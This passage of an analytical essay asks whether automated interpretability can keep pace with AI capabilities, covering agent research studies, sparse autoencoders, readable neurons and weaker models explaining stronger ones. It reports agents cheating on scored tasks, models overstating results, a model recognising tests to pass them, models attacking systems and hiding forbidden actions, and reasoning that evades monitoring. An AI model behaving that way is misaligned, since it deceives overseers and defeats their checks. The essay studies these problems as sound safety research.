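The problem suited agents because public benchmarks already existed, each attempt took half an hour, and a program decided whether an attempt had worked. Chen and colleagues add that automatic scoring makes automation safer, because an agent's mistakes can't slip past a person with flawed judgement. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

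An earlier Anthropic study suggests that such results may not carry over to production models. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine copies of Claude reached a nearly perfect score on the task in five days, easily outperforming people. When Anthropic applied the winning method to its own production model, it found no statistically significant improvement. The August study had more success. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised that model's score on a set of behavioural audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the agent had been trying to improve that same score, so some of the gain may be specific to the audits.

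Automation has gone furthest in the parts of interpretability that have good scores. A search program can try thousands of versions of a circuit because it can measure how faithfully each one reproduces the model's behavior. No comparable score measures whether an explanation is true, and the existing scores for descriptions can be high for reasons other than accuracy.

Optimising the wrong score can waste human effort as well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders as an example. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with a given number of features. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say how much was enough or what a small improvement meant. The team learned far more from practical tests. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on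 the learned features would perform better on unfamiliar data, and the tests showed this was mostly false. Automated agents could have improved the reconstruction score faster, but they would have reached the same dead end, and reaching it sooner would have helped only if someone then ran the practical tests.

A better approach might be to copy the design of the August study and give interpretability agents several unrelated tests at once. An explanation might have to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, predict the effects of interventions and help an auditor find planted faults. The overall score could be the geometric mean of the test scores, so that failing any one test would bring it to zero. People would need to build those tests first. Chen and colleagues similarly propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what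 the agents find.

Chen and colleagues also doubt that alignment research will automatically keep up with capabilities. Some faults have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only when a model works on a task for days, so an agent studying them could test only a few ideas in the time it now takes to test hundreds. They therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

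### Inventing a method

A score that a program can compute doesn't guarantee success either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

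Both studies had a clear target, so something else must explain their different results. The agents in the August study could succeed with ideas already in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which came from an earlier paper. Epoch AI's task required an idea that the models couldn't look up. Chen and colleagues found that they could push agents towards novelty by rejecting proposals that another model judged too familiar. The resulting method did much better than the usual one in audits for power seeking but worse in audits for sycophancy.

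This fits what agents have done in interpretability, where they have mostly applied familiar ideas. Epoch AI's result is somewhat reassuring about whether interpretability can keep pace, because inventing training methods is part of capabilities research. If AI is poor at generating new ideas in both fields, both still depend on people for them.

The share of AI research that is automated may be growing quickly. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate came from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and contributed nothing elsewhere, research would have been only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger because Claude also helps with the work that people lead. The increase over six months matters more than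 the level in August.

A company-wide average can't show whether AI speeds up interpretability as much as it speeds up capabilities research. The fourth premise depends on that comparison, which nobody seems to have measured. The closest evidence is indirect. AI does best where results are easy to score, and capabilities research has more such results. On present evidence, AI probably speeds up capabilities research more than it speeds up explaining circuits, though perhaps not more than it speeds up finding them.

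### How much people need to understand

Interpretability can keep pace with AI capabilities more easily if people need to understand less about the models. Both of the best-known industrial teams have moved in this direction, starting with Google DeepMind's in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and seven colleagues, explains that the team had given up ambitious reverse engineering to work on specific safety problems. Near-complete explanations still seemed far out of reach, and the field's useful results had come from very incomplete ones. The team doesn't rule out that the ambitious approach could work with more time and investment.

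The main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers found a direction in activation space that represented this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They only needed to know where the model represents that it is being tested, not how it recognises a test. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda notes that this simple intervention worked better than more complex methods.

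Such a project takes about as much work for a large model as for a small one, apart from the computing, because researchers look for one direction rather than every mechanism. Automated agents could repeat it for each new model, but somebody has to know which question to ask. Anthropic's researchers, for example, looked for signs that the model recognized tests because a score of 0% seemed too good to be true.

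Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that the team's main goal had long been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. It now concentrates on research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction. The team changed focus mostly out of urgency. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

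Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepMind's team recommends starting with the simplest methods, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists reading a model's reasoning among them. If capable models do more of their thinking internally, that method will fail in more cases, and researchers will need other interpretability methods where reading the reasoning used to be enough.

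Some researchers think the practical turn sacrifices too much. A commenter on DeepMind's essay argued that asking what practical use each project will have draws people away from fundamental discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly objects that measuring everything by its practical effect leaves no room for understanding. It argues that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

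Agents can already help with practical interpretability tasks because those tasks provide scores. Fundamental ideas don't come with a score, and the evidence on invention suggests that agents are weak at developing them. If the field automates whatever it can measure, it may therefore shift towards practical work without anyone deciding that it should.

Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and argue that full understanding may be impossible, whether people or machines attempt it. They think neural networks, like the weather, have huge numbers of weakly interacting parts and are easier to describe at a higher level. Meteorologists, for example, predict the weather without following every molecule. A modern model's parameters also take up terabytes, while people want an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue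 that if such a short explanation were possible, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model.

The argument is strong against a short explanation of the whole model but weaker against short explanations of particular behaviours, which are what most researchers now want. Similarly, a programmer can look up how a large operating system opens a file, even though nobody can summarise the whole system in a paragraph. An AI system could in principle store an explanation far too long for any person to read, and answer people's questions about it. People would then depend on its answers, which brings back the problem of trust.

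Their point about exceptions is harder to answer. A short explanation leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. An account of a circuit that is right 99% of the time may not cover the 1% in which the model does something harmful. The published IOI circuit is a mild example, since it reproduces few of the model's errors. Automation could help if agents searched specifically for inputs on which an explanation fails.

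Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, an approach called representation engineering. Subtracting the direction for recognising tests is a similar technique. They also say that the field has had almost no returns after more than a decade of effort, which was a harsh but defensible summary in May 2025. Since then, natural language autoencoders have helped to find the cause of a real fault in Claude Opus 4.6, so the field now has some returns. However, one of the methods that produced them reads activations without explaining any mechanism.

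### Whether neurons are easier to read than researchers thought

Others have concluded that the networks are simpler than the field had believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers can already understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata helped write *Zoom In*, which described a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. That neuron became a standard example of unrelated features packed into one unit, but Cammarata now thinks he and others misread it. According to Newsroom America, he believes it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

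The essay reports that researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames problems with the network's architecture, made worse by weak tools. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If the same is true of large language models, researchers won't need sparse autoencoders to find the right units, because the network already has them. This would remove an expensive step and avoid the problem that two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features.

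A companion study applies the idea to language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons are sparse, and that short descriptions written by agents fit the neurons and predict when they will be active. Because a neuron can do more than one thing, the team groups the circuits it takes part in into "modes". One neuron, for example, responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about exceptions applies to rare modes like this one, since a description that covered only Colorado would miss the tornado mode and still be right nearly all the time.

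These claims conflict with some earlier findings. Very few of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL scored well, although GPT-4 was a much weaker explainer than current models. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. Testing the descriptions on several unrelated text datasets would help confirm the new results.

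The Information reported that the essay interested Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire. Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that it was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Hilton's estimate of 0.01% was also a response to the essay. Cammarata himself calls it an informal essay and a working hypothesis.

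Potts's objection seems right about explanation, even if Cammarata is right about neurons. Most neurons in the network that learned modular addition were easy to describe individually, but someone still had to work out what they computed together. Readable neurons would make this easier, because an agent could start from reliable descriptions and focus on how the neurons combine. Cammarata expects progress to come from agents that run such experiments at very large scale. That is a reasonable hope, but the evidence so far mostly concerns single neurons.

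### Weaker models that explain stronger ones

To keep pace with AI capabilities, automated interpretability has to explain the newest and most capable model. That model could be used to explain itself. It has the necessary ability, and the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built began as copies of the model under study. But the explanations are meant to help people judge whether the model can be trusted, and an untrustworthy model might produce misleading ones. An older, weaker model that people have used for longer, as in Nanda's original plan, would be safer, provided that it is capable enough to explain the newer one.

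tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, a post of November 2026 on the forum LessWrong, argues that it can. The post relies on the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. If a small model and a large one have similar concepts, the small one can interpret the large one's activations in terms it already has. The post compares this to a party game in which a player has to describe a secret word using a vocabulary of only 33 words. A good player can often get the idea across even though the word itself isn't available.

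The comparison also suggests where the approach could fail. The game is easy with words that both players know, such as "chocolate" and "salt". But a stronger model might use a concept that the weaker one doesn't have, such as a new idea in mathematics or an unfamiliar way to attack a computer network. Safety researchers most want to know about abilities like these. The weaker model would probably describe the concept with the nearest one it knows, and people reading the description would have no sign that anything was missing.

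Most experiments on automated interpretability have used an explainer far more capable than its subject, as when Claude Opus 5 searched the features of Gemma-2-9B. Good results from these experiments may therefore overstate how well automation would work on a frontier model.

The August study is a partial exception, because Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. However, the gap was very small (156 for Sonnet 5 and 158 for the Opus checkpoint), and Sonnet 5 worked only on the model's behaviour. To find out how large a gap is tolerable, researchers could plant the same hidden goal in a series of increasingly capable models and ask a single weaker agent to find it in each. If the agent's success fell steadily, they could estimate how soon each generation of explainers would need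 replacing.
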